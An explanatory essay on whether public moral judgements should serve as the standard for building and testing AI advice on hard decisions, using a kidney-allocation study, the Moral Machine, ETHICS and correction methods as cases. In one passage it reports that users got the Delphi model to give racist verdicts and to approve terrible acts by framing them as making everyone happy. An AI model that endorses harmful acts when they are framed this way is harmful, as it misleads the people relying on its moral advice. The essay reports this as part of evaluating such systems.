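# Should human moral judgements be the standard for AI advice on hard decisions?

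## Human moral judgements as a yardstick for AI advice

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now advise people on moral decisions, such as how to treat a dying patient, whether to report a colleague or who should receive a scarce organ. Researchers who test this advice usually compare it with what people judge to be right. However, people's moral judgements can be prejudiced or unstable, and people disagree on hard cases. People therefore dispute whether these judgements should be the standard, and the answer affects how companies build these systems and how anyone checks them.

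Suppose a hospital has one donor kidney and two patients who need it. One patient is 30, had five alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis and has skin cancer in remission. The other is 70, had one drink a month and has no other major health problem. A computer system advises the transplant team to choose the 70-year-old. Following up the patient who receives the kidney would test the medical forecast by showing how long the kidney lasted, but it would not show how much age or past drinking should count.

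Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues recruited 289 people online for *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) and asked them to choose which of two fictional patients should receive a single kidney. The patients differed in age (30 or 70), drinking (light or heavy) and general health (skin cancer in remission or no other major problem). Each participant judged all 28 possible pairs of the eight resulting profiles. Participants chose the healthy, light-drinking 30-year-old in 94.0% of the comparisons that included that profile, and the heavy-drinking 70-year-old with skin cancer in remission in 6.4%.

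The two patients at the hospital fall in the middle of the ranking. The researchers placed them using the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way of turning many pairwise comparisons into one score per profile. If profile *i* has score *p*ᵢ and profile *j* has score *p*ⱼ, the probability that a person picks *i* over *j* is *p*ᵢ / (*p*ᵢ + *p*ⱼ). The 70-year-old's score was 0.070 and the 30-year-old's was 0.036, so the model predicts that about 66 people in 100 would choose the 70-year-old, as the system recommended, and about 34 would choose the 30-year-old.

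The hospital's system is *decision support*, which means that it recommends or informs and a person decides. A *moral judgement* is a person's verdict on what is right, wrong or better in a case, with or without stated reasons. A *reference standard* is the set of answers that someone uses to build, score or audit an AI system's advice. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring answers to them. Engineers call the answers that a benchmark treats as correct its *ground truth*, even if some of them are wrong.

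*MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) points out that mathematics and programming problems often have objectively correct answers, whereas moral dilemmas allow several defensible conclusions. The usual defence of relying on human judgement anyway is that nothing better is available. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot et al., 2026) accepts that human judgement is the best proxy where ground truth is missing, and adds that people are mostly competent moral reasoners, particularly when a case is clear. But the kidney case is unclear, as are most cases on which people need advice.

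### Four uses of the same answers

Human judgements can do several different jobs, and a set of answers that is fit for one may be unfit for another.

Human moral judgements can be a *training target*, meaning that designers build the system to reproduce them. Freedman and colleagues did this with a program for kidney exchanges, where patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. Their program first finds the largest possible number of transplants. It uses the survey scores only to break ties between solutions that reach that number. In simulations, pairs whose patient had the best-liked profile found a match nearly twice as often as pairs whose patient had the least-liked one.

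The researchers used the scores only to break ties because no participant had chosen between one patient of one kind and two of another. The scores also don't measure how much each patient matters. The top profile scored 1.00 and the next 0.24 because people rarely preferred the second patient to the first, not because the first patient's life is four times as important. The answers can support an ordering of patients, and the researchers used them only for that. They also advised against using the results in a real exchange without involving doctors, patients and policymakers. Participants had spent an average of seven minutes on the survey, or about 15 seconds a choice.

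Human judgements can also supply a *test score*. The designers may build the system however they like, and a tester computes its *agreement rate*, the share of cases in which its verdict matches the reference standard. The 8,092 choices in the kidney survey could be that standard, but they would be a poor test of a system that had learned from them, since a high score would show little more than successful copying. A plain agreement rate also doesn't reflect how divided people are. A system loses one point for recommending the 30-year-old in the hospital case, and it loses the same for preferring the least-liked profile to the best-liked, although the scores imply that fewer than one person in 100 would agree with that second choice.

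An auditor can use the survey answers as a comparator, to measure where the system and the public differ without assuming that the public is right. Participants chose the 70-year-old light drinker with cancer in 36.3% of comparisons and the 70-year-old heavy drinker without cancer in 23.6%. They may have had a sound medical reason, or they may have been punishing the drinker. If they were punishing the drinker, the answers are a bad training target, because the system would learn to punish drinkers too. But an auditor can use the same prejudice to check whether the system has copied the public's attitude, exaggerated it or avoided it. Removing the prejudice from the answers beforehand would make this check impossible, even though it would improve them for training.

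The last use of human judgements is to set a *minimum* that advice must meet, which is possible only when a large majority gives the same answer. Hardly anyone would give the kidney to the heavy-drinking 70-year-old with cancer over the healthy, light-drinking 30-year-old, so a system that recommended it would fail. Freedman and colleagues had earlier surveyed 100 people about which attributes an allocation policy should consider. Most did not accept race as a ground for priority, and a hospital could make that a rule too. But a minimum doesn't settle the hospital's actual case, because either recommendation would pass.

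### What people judge, why they judge it and where they err

A survey can show who people think should get the kidney, but deciding who should get it takes a further argument. In *Position*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish two tasks. The first is to predict P(*j* | *q*, π), the distribution of judgements *j* that a population π would give on a moral question *q*. The second is to take the question and a moral theory *T*, and produce a judgement with a justification that validly derives it from the principles of *T*. Forecasting that 66 people in 100 would pick the 70-year-old is an example of the first task. Deriving a recommendation from the principle "give the kidney where it will add the most years of life" is an example of the second, and might well favour the 30-year-old. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

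Validly deriving a recommendation from a moral theory does not show that the recommendation is right, because the theory may be wrong. The derivation also gives people who reject the theory no reason to accept the recommendation.

Verdicts also need to be separated from the reasons for them. Two systems might both recommend the 70-year-old, one on the grounds that heavy drinking may harm the new kidney and the other on the grounds that drinkers deserve less. They may then disagree about a patient who drank heavily but whose drinking poses no risk to the transplant. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) found a gap of this kind on 500 short test cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, leading models that newer ones have since overtaken, matched the majority verdict of human annotators in 88–89% of cases, yet cited a different mix of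 moral grounds. The researchers were right to treat the majority verdict as a "pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth", since it came from only three annotators per case.

Joshua May, a philosopher at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, makes a related distinction between moral performance and moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), the university's news service, describes a paper in *Nature* that he wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Moral performance means producing morally appropriate outputs, while moral competence also requires basing those outputs on morally relevant considerations. The UAB Reporter article gives organ allocation as an example of a decision where people should have evidence of a model's competence before relying on it.

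Human judgements can go wrong through bias or scatter, which need different remedies. *Bias* is a systematic influence on a judgement by something that should not affect it. *Scatter* is unsystematic variation between people, or in one person over time. If each person rates the strength of a patient's claim to the kidney, the rating can be written as *t* + *b* + *e*, where *t* is the right answer, *b* is a bias that everyone shares and *e* is the person's own scatter. Averaging the ratings of *n* people leaves *b* unchanged but shrinks the typical size of the scatter by a factor of √*n*, provided that their scatter is independent. For 289 people the factor is 17.

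To remove a bias, researchers need some idea of what to look for. Freedman and colleagues suspected that a patient's position on the screen might sway people, so they reversed the order of the two patients for half of the participants, which would roughly cancel out any general preference for the upper patient. This kind of method can't remove a prejudice against drinkers, because drinking is part of the case.

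The formula also requires a right answer *t*, which some philosophers would deny exists for a choice like this one. And some disagreement is neither bias nor scatter. A participant who always favours the younger patient may hold a different view of fairness, and averaging gives more weight to the majority's view without showing that hers is wrong.

### How human judgements enter a language model

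Much of the current debate concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. In *pretraining*, developers adjust the model's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text, and it contains their moral opinions, good and bad. In *fine-tuning*, developers train the model further on example answers or on people's ratings of its own answers. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people pick the better of two answers, and training makes answers of the preferred kind more likely.

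Human judgements have thus shaped a model before anyone tests it against human judgements, so the test is less independent than it looks. It can be even less independent if the training text included the test cases, which is a risk with any published benchmark.

AI systems now also contaminate data on human judgements. Kilov and colleagues warn that people who answer online surveys increasingly submit AI-generated text, and they cite estimates that between 30% and 90% of responses may be compromised. Such a wide range mostly shows how little is known about the extent of the problem. Freedman and colleagues ran their kidney surveys in 2016 and 2017, before chatbots of this kind existed. Anyone repeating the work today would have to check that the answers came from people rather than AI systems.

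### What researchers compare models with

The best count of current practice is in *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026), a survey of research that tests the moral competence of language models. Between March and July 2025, the team searched scholarly databases with phrases such as "moral reasoning" and "large language model", and used two AI search tools to find more papers. Two people, with help from chatbots, screened the results for papers that dated from 2020 or later, tested language models rather than only theorising about them, and proposed or applied a method for evaluating morality or moral reasoning. The team then read the full texts, dropped papers with a narrower subject, and followed citations backwards and forwards until six rounds had turned up nothing new.

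This left 69 papers, 34 of them from 2024 alone. All but one tested the verdicts that models reach. The survey also counted how researchers assessed the answers, and a single paper could fall under several headings:

| What the researchers did | Papers (of 69) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compared verdicts with a reference standard | 52 | 75% |
| Asked models to justify their verdicts | 33 | 48% |
| Checked consistency across similar cases or repeated questions | 28 | 41% |
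| Assessed the quality of the reasoning | 27 | 39% |
| Assessed whether verdicts were reasonable | 10 | 15% |

The reference standards ranged from the answers of crowd-workers, people paid to do small online tasks, to the judgements of experts. The 75% therefore measures how common it is to have a reference standard, not support for the public's view in particular.

A test of reasonableness checks whether a verdict falls within an acceptable range, not whether it matches a single answer key. In the hospital case, it might pass both recommendations and then assess the reasons for each. Snoswell and colleagues favour this approach because they hold that most complex moral questions have no ground truth to match. Their figure of 10 papers seems to conflict with their own discussion, which describes the acceptable-range test as "still untouched". Presumably the 10 came close to such a test without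 fully carrying it out. Either way, such tests are rare, and matching an answer key was the normal method up to mid-2025, when the search ended.

### Four views of the standard

People disagree about whose moral judgements, if anyone's, should be the standard. Some would use the public's, since any member of the public may one day need a kidney or have a relative who does. Others would start with the public's judgements but first correct them for the effects of ignorance, haste and prejudice. A third group would have people trained in ethics or medicine set out what a good analysis of the case must cover. A fourth thinks that no set of human judgements should be the standard and that advice needs testing in some other way. Part of the disagreement is about values, but much of it depends on questions that evidence can address: how reliable people's moral judgements are, whether their biases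 carry over into AI recommendations, and what it shows when a system agrees with them. The answers also affect which of the four uses, from training target to bare minimum, human judgements are fit for.

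## The view that the public's judgements should be the standard

On this view, an AI system that advises on moral decisions should be held to the judgements of the people who will live with those decisions. In the kidney case, that means asking ordinary people which patient they would choose and using their answers to build or score the system. Two arguments support the view, one about who is entitled to a say and one about whose answers are most likely to be right when no answer key exists.

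Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, made the entitlement argument about self-driving cars. They held that neither engineers nor ethicists should decide alone how a car distributes harm in an unavoidable crash. Part of their reason was that a solution ethicists agreed on would still be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. This reason supports only the conclusion that designers must know what the public thinks. Concluding that the public's view should prevail also requires a claim about fairness, that people who may be hit by the car, or may need the kidney, should not have to live under rules in which they had no say.

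The alternative to asking the public is often a committee. Freedman and colleagues point out that committees commonly set the priorities in kidney exchanges in an opaque and ad hoc way. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, a follow-up to the kidney study, adds that this excludes most of the people the exchange serves and leaves the committee to guess at society's values. Even quite flawed public judgements could therefore improve on current practice.

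The other argument starts from the lack of agreed moral principles that an engineer could program. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, note that philosophers have debated such principles for centuries, and propose combining people's opinions on particular dilemmas instead. Freedman and colleagues similarly argue that ethicists support many different moral theories, that it is hard to justify picking one, and that the theories are often too vague to program. On this view, human judgement about cases is the best available proxy for the right answer, and may even be a good one, since different people's mistakes could cancel out.

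The two arguments don't always favour asking the same people. Patients waiting for a kidney have the most at stake, so the argument about entitlement favours asking them. But a 70-year-old on the waiting list gains from a rule that ignores age, so her judgement about whether age should count may be unreliable.

### Turning choices into a rule

Freedman and colleagues first asked each of 100 participants to name four patient attributes that a policy for prioritising kidney patients morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. Age came up 80 times as something to consider. Health that depends on behaviour, such as diet or drug use, came up 53 times, and other health problems 44 times. Having dependents came next with only 18 mentions, so the researchers kept the top three. The instructions had given age as an example, which probably raised its count.

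A new group of 289 people then chose between pairs of patients, and the Bradley-Terry model turned those choices into a score for each profile. The predicted share of people choosing patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores, so scores of 1 and 0.25 predict that 1 / 1.25, or 80%, choose A. Scores of 4 and 1 give the same prediction, because only the ratio matters.

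Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed choices most probable. The fit is rarely perfect. In an example from the researchers, 63 of 100 people choose patient *a* over *b*, 72 choose *a* over *c*, and 58 choose *b* over *c*. The best-fitting scores are 1.00, 0.57 and 0.40, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The model also can't reproduce all three majorities if most people prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*.

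The scores then go into the program that matches donors with patients. Suppose one pair has a patient with blood type A and a donor with type B, while two other pairs each have a type B patient and a type A donor. The first pair can swap kidneys with either of the others but not with both. The program first runs with every patient counting equally, and finds that at most two patients can receive a kidney. It then runs again and, among the solutions that reach this number, picks the one with the highest total score. In effect, it chooses between the two type B patients by their age, drinking and general health.

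Using the public's scores to break ties mainly affected the pairs who are hardest to match. In simulations of five years of matching, about 62% of pairs found a match whether or not the program used the scores, and for most blood types the scores made little difference to anyone's chances. They made a large difference to the hardest-to-match pairs, those whose patient has type O blood or whose donor has type AB.

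Freedman and colleagues also replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, and the results barely changed. This is reassuring, because the sizes of the scores are the hardest part to interpret. But it also means a narrow preference counts as much as an overwhelming one. If the hospital's two patients were tied in an exchange, the 70-year-old would get the kidney every time on a predicted split of 66 to 34.

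### From the Moral Machine to Delphi

The largest collection of public moral judgements came from the Moral Machine, a website that showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked whom the car should spare. Awad and colleagues gathered 39.61 million decisions from more than 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The accidents varied nine factors, including the number of people at risk, their ages and whether they were crossing the road legally. Visitors' strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. With the other factors averaged out, young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones.

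*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) reports that Awad described the project's original purpose as purely descriptive. Noothigattu and colleagues, who included Awad and two other members of the Moral Machine team, saw a further use for the data, which was to automate the decisions. They took 18,254,285 choices by 1,303,778 visitors and built a system in four steps:

1. Collect each voter's choices between pairs of outcomes.
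2. Estimate how much weight each voter gives to each of 23 features of an outcome, such as the number of girls who would die. Adding up the weights gives the outcome's value to that voter.
3. Average the weights of all the voters into a single set.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, use the averaged weights to value each possible outcome, and pick the highest.

The researchers proved that, under their assumptions about how people's choices vary, most common voting rules would produce the same winner. They meant the system as a last resort, for cases where the car has no technical solution and the law doesn't specify what to do.

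However, averaging voters' weights can give a different result from a majority vote. Suppose one voter's weights favour swerving by 2 units, and two voters' weights each favour staying on course by 0.5 units. The average favours swerving by a third of a unit, so the car swerves, although two of the three voters favour staying on course.

When a dilemma had two possible outcomes, the averaged weights picked the same one as a simulated vote among the individual voters' models 98.2% of the time. The third step therefore loses little information, but the voters' models may still have been inaccurate. Visitors had made only about 14 choices each, and in simulations with 20 features, 30 choices per voter led to the correct winner just 74.6% of the time. A figure of this kind also can't show that the car's decisions would be morally right.

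Researchers then moved from crashes to written descriptions of everyday conduct. In 2020 Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues released ETHICS, a set of short scenarios with answers from crowd-workers. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), in *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, call it probably the most-cited dataset for testing the ethical capabilities of language models. The Allen Institute for AI used crowd judgements for training instead. Its language model Delphi, put online in 2021, had learned from about 1.7 million of them and answered questions about conduct with short verdicts such as "it's wrong". Users soon got racist verdicts from it, and found that they could make it approve of terrible acts by adding that the acts would make everybody happy.

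General-purpose chatbots have since taken over Delphi's role, because they answer the same questions and can also give reasons. Newer tests of these chatbots depend less on a crowd's verdicts. *MoReBench* scores a model's reasoning with rubrics, which are weighted lists of points that a good analysis should cover. Kilov and colleagues created MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 short cases, to check whether a model names the same moral considerations when irrelevant details or an unrelated chat surround the case. Their scoring needs no human answers, but they assume that models do well on the plain versions of such cases. They base that assumption on earlier comparisons with people, so the test still relies indirectly on human judgement.

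### What counting votes can do

The idea that a crowd can be wiser than its members has an exact form, the Condorcet jury theorem, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right. Each of *n* people picks the right one with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *n* is odd. The probability that the majority is right is then

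P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every number *k* of correct votes from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of *n*. If *p* is 0.6, one person is right 60% of the time, a majority of 11 people about 75% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. Noothigattu and colleagues count on something like this when they expect most of the careless answers in the Moral Machine data to cancel out.

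If *p* is below a half, the same arithmetic makes the crowd less likely to be right than a single member. If a shared bias lowers *p* to 0.4, the majority in a group of 101 people is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that figure further.

The bias can make the majority wrong even if most people don't share it and do better than chance. Suppose a third of the population always picks the wrong patient out of prejudice against drinkers, and everyone else is right with probability 0.6. A person drawn at random is then right with probability ⅔ × 0.6 = 0.4, so the majority of 101 people drawn at random will almost always be wrong.

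The vote totals don't show whether *p* is above or below a half. If *p* is 0.6, about 60 of the 101 people choose the right patient, and if it is 0.4, about 60 choose the wrong one, so the split looks the same in both cases. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether people's moral judgements tend to be right more than half the time, and some of that evidence is discouraging, since a change of wording can be enough to change a verdict.

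Real voters aren't fully independent either. People who grew up in the same culture or follow the same news tend to make the same mistakes, so a vote of a thousand of them may be little more reliable than a vote of a hundred. The theorem supports using the public's judgements as a proxy only where people's errors are mostly independent, which is least likely where a prejudice is widespread.

### Preferences that a designer should not follow

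Visitors to the Moral Machine tended to spare executives over homeless people. This preference was widespread and clear, though weaker than the preference for saving more lives. Even so, a car company could hardly defend programming it into a car.

Official rules also conflict with some of the results. In 2017 a German government commission on automated driving said that any distinction based on personal features, including age, should be prohibited. This rule also forbids acting on the much stronger preference for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues did not think policymakers had to follow public opinion here, but they warned of a strong backlash the first time a car sacrificed a child under a rule that gave children no priority.

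However, the public probably does not want cars to treat people unequally. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, noticed that Moral Machine visitors had to choose whom to kill and could not ask for equal treatment. They recruited 3,003 people in samples roughly matching the populations of the United States and Britain, and analysed the answers of 2,352, excluding nearly all the others for failing attention checks. Some participants had to choose between two groups, as on the website, and 87.7% of them would save women over men. Others could also choose to treat the two groups equally, and 97.9% did so.

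People may have chosen the equal-treatment option only because it didn't mention killing. Bigman and Gray therefore ran a second study with 843 Americans, in which the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still wanted cars to ignore gender (92.6%) and social status (84.7%). Lawfulness was the exception, as 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law over people who weren't.

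These results counter the charge that the public wants cars to favour people of higher social status. But they also show how much the findings depend on whoever writes the questions. When the questions left out the option to treat people equally, a public that overwhelmingly favours equality appeared to rank lives.

The kidney survey had the same gap. Participants had to give the kidney to one patient or the other, so they could not say that age should not count or that a lottery would be fairest. In the earlier survey of attributes, age came up 10 times as something that a policy ought not to consider.

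### Who answers

The people who answer a survey may differ from those whom the decisions affect. Visitors to the Moral Machine chose to take part, and among the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, the number per country ranged from 101 to 448,125. Only 492,921 people, about a fifth of the total, filled in the optional questions about themselves.

Among those who did, no difference of age, gender, education, income, politics or religion reversed any of the nine main preferences. A sample better balanced on these six characteristics might therefore have changed the strength of the preferences more than their direction. However, this doesn't cover differences the questions left out, such as whether a person can drive or walks to work along a busy road.

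A more serious problem with the kidney survey is that its participants may have known too little to judge well. Freedman and colleagues recruited them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and presumably few had needed a transplant. The researchers also say that people making such judgements for real should have access to expert advice, for example on the outlook for a patient with skin cancer in remission. Without such advice, some participants may have turned down the patients with cancer because they overestimated the danger.

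A project on food donations avoided both difficulties. Noothigattu and colleagues report that some of their team worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that passes donated food to organisations such as food pantries. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, all of whom knew the work. Many compared up to 100 pairs of options, and the resulting models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy. The people with a claim to be heard were also well informed, which is much harder to arrange for kidneys, where almost anyone could one day be a patient.

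AI-generated answers add to the problem. Kilov and colleagues cite evidence that results can become unreliable when only 3–7% of the answers are fake.

### Errors in the answer key

A test can also go wrong because its labels, the answers it treats as correct, are poor. Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin, who both trained as academic philosophers, checked the labels in ETHICS by relabelling 100 random items from each of the three parts of the dataset based on moral theories. These parts covered utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much good they do; deontology, which judges them by duties and rules; and virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

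| Problem | Part of ETHICS | Share of items checked |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors disagreed with the crowd-workers' label | Utilitarianism | 19% |
| The item needed more context to answer | Utilitarianism | 17% |
| The item needed more context to answer | Deontology | 8% |
| Knowing what is physically impossible was enough to answer | Deontology | 18% |

If the auditors were right about the 19%, a system that answered every utilitarianism item in their sample correctly would score only 81%. A system could score higher only by repeating some of the crowd-workers' mistakes. Gains near the top of the scale might then reflect closer imitation of the crowd rather than better moral judgement.

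The 19% figure is based on only 100 items, so the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 28%. Disagreement also isn't always error. The utilitarianism items ask which of two situations is more pleasant, and training in philosophy doesn't obviously make anyone a better judge of that than a crowd-worker. The auditors' training is more relevant to their other complaint about these items, that pleasantness is the wrong thing to ask about, because many utilitarians think that things besides pleasure matter.

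The deontology results are easier to accept, because an item that people can answer just by knowing what is physically impossible doesn't test ethics, whoever labels it. But the fault is in the writing, and experts could write equally bad items. The audit therefore gives a strong reason to check crowd-sourced test sets and a weaker reason to distrust the public's moral judgement.

### Removing forbidden attributes

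Defenders of the public's judgements can respond to prejudice by removing the information that triggers it. Freedman and colleagues left race out of their patient descriptions, so their program could not learn a preference about race from the answers. They acknowledge that subtler biases could remain. For example, drinking may be more common in some social groups, so a penalty for drinking could fall more heavily on them.

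*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects, in a discussion of the Moral Machine, that leaving out race is itself an ethical choice. The resulting system no longer describes people's values accurately, and it isn't based on an ethical theory either. Anyone who edits public opinion needs a standard for the editing that isn't simply public opinion.

Freedman and colleagues have a partial answer, because the participants in their survey of attributes had themselves rejected race as a consideration. On this approach, people's general judgements about what should count limit the effect of their judgements about particular patients. This seems reasonable, since many people would be ashamed of a prejudice that shows in their choices and would reject it if asked about it directly.

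But the public's general judgements don't reliably exclude the attributes that a hospital should ignore. An attribute was eligible if more people said it ought to count than said it ought not to. A criminal record met this test by 9 to 4, and a patient's contribution to society by 7 to 3. Both were excluded only because so few people mentioned them, and the researchers suspected that direct questions would have found more support for using criminal records. A designer who wants to be certain of excluding such attributes needs a reason that doesn't depend on how many people support using them, such as a law or a principle of equal treatment.

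### Matching the spread of opinion

Another reply is to keep the disagreement in the data by using *soft labels*, which record how likely each answer is, or what share of people would give it. In the hospital case, an ordinary label would be "the 70-year-old", while a soft label would be 0.66 for the 70-year-old and 0.34 for the 30-year-old.

A tester can then score a system by the squared difference between the probability it gives an answer and that answer's soft label. A system that is certain of the 30-year-old gives the 70-year-old a probability of 0, so its penalty is 0.66², or about 0.44. A system that is certain the least-liked profile should beat the best-liked one gets a penalty of about 0.99. A plain agreement rate would count the two mistakes equally.

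Kozminski University's *Does AI have a “better conscience” than we do?* describes a large application of soft labels. Alina Landowska and Maciej Skórski used more than 250,000 human judgements about whether short texts, such as tweets and news extracts, involved moral themes like harm or cheating. They built a statistical model to estimate how reliable each person was and how certain the group's answer was, rather than letting the majority decide. They compared Claude, DeepSeek and Llama models with these estimates. On average, the models ranked among the top 25% of the human annotators. They missed moral content two to four times less often than people did, but sometimes flagged it where many people would not.

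The average annotator missed the moral content in more than half of the texts that had any, even though the standard itself came from annotators. Presumably the statistical model gave much more weight to some people's answers than to others', so a text could count as having moral content even if many people had seen none in it. If so, the standard had already shifted from public opinion towards the opinion of the annotators whom the model rated as reliable. The task was also easier than giving advice, because noticing that a text involves harm doesn't settle what anyone should do about it.

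Freedman's follow-up study applied the same idea to the kidney exchange. She used the 289 participants' answers to estimate how the importance of age, drinking and cancer varied from person to person. Each time a new pair joined the simulated exchange, the program drew one set of priorities at random from this spread and used it to value the patients who could receive that donor's kidney. Most draws favoured the popular profiles, but some favoured others.

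Freedman measured success by how the patients who received kidneys ranked in the drawn orders of preference, from 1 for the most preferred of the eight profiles to 8 for the least. The median rank was 3.24 with the new method, 3.66 with a single set of scores and 4.06 with no priorities. All three versions matched about 62% of patients. The test favoured the new method because it used the same drawn preferences that the program had tried to satisfy. The result shows that the program did what Freedman designed it to do, but not that the participants would have preferred its decisions.

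Drawing priorities at random has a drawback for patients, because two people with identical profiles can fare differently. Some would call this a fair lottery because it gives every opinion some influence, but those opinions include prejudices. If one person in ten would refuse a kidney to any heavy drinker, about one draw in ten will reflect that, so a designer who wants to match the spread of opinion still has to decide which attributes to leave out.

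A decision-support system can simply tell the transplant team that about two thirds of the public would choose the 70-year-old. The team would then know how many people are likely to object to either decision, but would still have to work out which patient should get the kidney.

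## The view that judgements should be corrected before they are used

The participants in the kidney survey chose quickly and without medical advice. Some philosophers would still start from judgements like theirs, but would ask what the same people would choose if they knew the relevant facts, thought clearly and were impartial. On this view, these corrected choices are the right standard for an AI system, even if they differ from what most people say today.

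Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, argue that people already regard ignorance, confusion and bias as faults in moral judgements. People criticise each other's judgements on these grounds, even if they overlook the same faults in their own. The paper describes a transplant surgeon who got a call at 3 a.m. and had a few minutes to decide which of his patients would receive a dead donor's kidney. He was groggy, had no time to read their charts, and presumably liked some patients more than others. He would probably not want a computer to learn from the choice he made that night.

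### The ideal observer and reflective equilibrium

The view draws on two ideas from moral philosophy. One is the *ideal observer*, an imaginary judge without the failings that distort real people's judgements. The philosopher Roderick Firth gave the best-known account in 1952. He held that calling an act wrong means that such an observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with disapproval. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) summarises Firth's observer as someone who knows every non-ethical fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal interest in the matter, feels no passion about it, judges consistently, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth left out ethical facts because it would be circular to define wrongness by the reactions of someone who already knew what was wrong.

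Some philosophers think that the observer's approval makes an act right, while others think that the act is right or wrong regardless and the observer is merely good at detecting which. This distinction, which Kawall sets out, affects how much an AI model of the observer could prove. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg make only the weaker claim that the observer's judgement is evidence of what is right, so even a perfect model of the observer could be wrong.

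The other idea comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that ethics should start from *considered judgements*, which people make with relevant information, after reflection and without a personal stake. He later described how to fit such judgements together with general principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* defines this method as adjusting principles and judgements to each other in light of relevant argument and theory, and calls it the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

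Suppose someone judges that the 30-year-old should get the hospital's kidney, on the principle that a kidney should go where it will add the most years of life. That principle also implies that a rich patient should come before a poor one if rich people live longer. She finds that unacceptable, so she changes the principle to ignore differences in life expectancy that come from poverty. In another case she may trust the principle and give up her judgement. She reaches *reflective equilibrium* when her principles and judgements agree and she sees no reason to change either.

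The equilibrium is *narrow* if she has only made her own views consistent, and *wide* if she has also weighed them against rival theories and the arguments for those theories. A consistent bigot could reach a narrow equilibrium, so the method depends heavily on the quality of the starting judgements and on the person's willingness to consider other views.

### Modelling what informed people would say

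Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg propose to approximate an ideal observer with machine learning. Sinnott-Armstrong had worked with Freedman on the original kidney study, and the new method extends it:

1. Ask the public and medical staff which features of a patient should affect who gets a kidney, and which should not.
2. Merge duplicate answers, clarify vague ones, and add features that ethicists have proposed.
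3. Show the edited list to new participants, and sort the features into those that people see as relevant, irrelevant or controversial.
4. Ask participants to choose between patients when the features conflict, for example when one patient is younger and the other has waited longer. Participants may also choose to flip a coin.
5. Use machine learning to build a model that predicts each person's choices.
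6. Adjust the model to predict what the person would choose without ignorance, confusion or bias.

The coin flip fixes a fault in the earlier survey, which forced participants to favour one patient. But a longer list of features produces too many pairs to ask about. Three features gave only 28 pairs in the kidney survey, while nine features with two values each give 512 profiles and 130,816 pairs. At 15 seconds a choice, one participant would need about 545 hours to judge them all. Researchers therefore have to ask about a small selection of pairs and rely on the model for the rest.

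The last step needs a separate method for each kind of error. To measure the effect of ignorance, researchers give participants different amounts of information and see whether their choices change. To detect confusion, they vary the number of features that participants see, say from three to nine. If a feature affects someone's choices only when she sees many others, she may have lost track of them. To reduce bias, they hide features that participants call irrelevant, such as race. A postcode can still be a clue to race, so they also compare how often the model favours Black and white patients who are otherwise alike, and correct any gap.

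The inspiration for this step came from Thurgood Marshall, a justice of the US Supreme Court, who wrote in 1972 that most Americans knew too little about the death penalty to judge it and would reject it if they knew more. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg say that research has confirmed this, citing one study from 1976. A single study of one punishment is weak support for a general method, but it shows that researchers can test a claim about what informed people would think. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also acknowledge that their corrections were rough suggestions and that their team had not tried all of them.

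### Testing public preferences against ethical theories

Information may not remove a prejudice. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, therefore add a stage at which ethical theories can overrule the public. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect the public's preferences in a large survey.
2. Screen out unreliable answers, such as those that depend on the wording or on a passing mood. Participants should represent the population, understand the issue and have time to think.
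3. Have a group of policymakers, ethicists, other experts and members of the public compare the remaining preferences with the main ethical theories and principles.
4. Base policy on preferences that several theories support, and reject those that most reasonable theories oppose.

Rawls's method is usually a way for one person to improve her own views, and she may revise her theories as well as her judgements. In the collective version, the theories stay fixed and the aim is to find a policy that fits both the public's views and as many theories as possible. A policy with several independent justifications is easier to defend to people who disagree about ethics, and is less likely to depend on a mistake in one theory.

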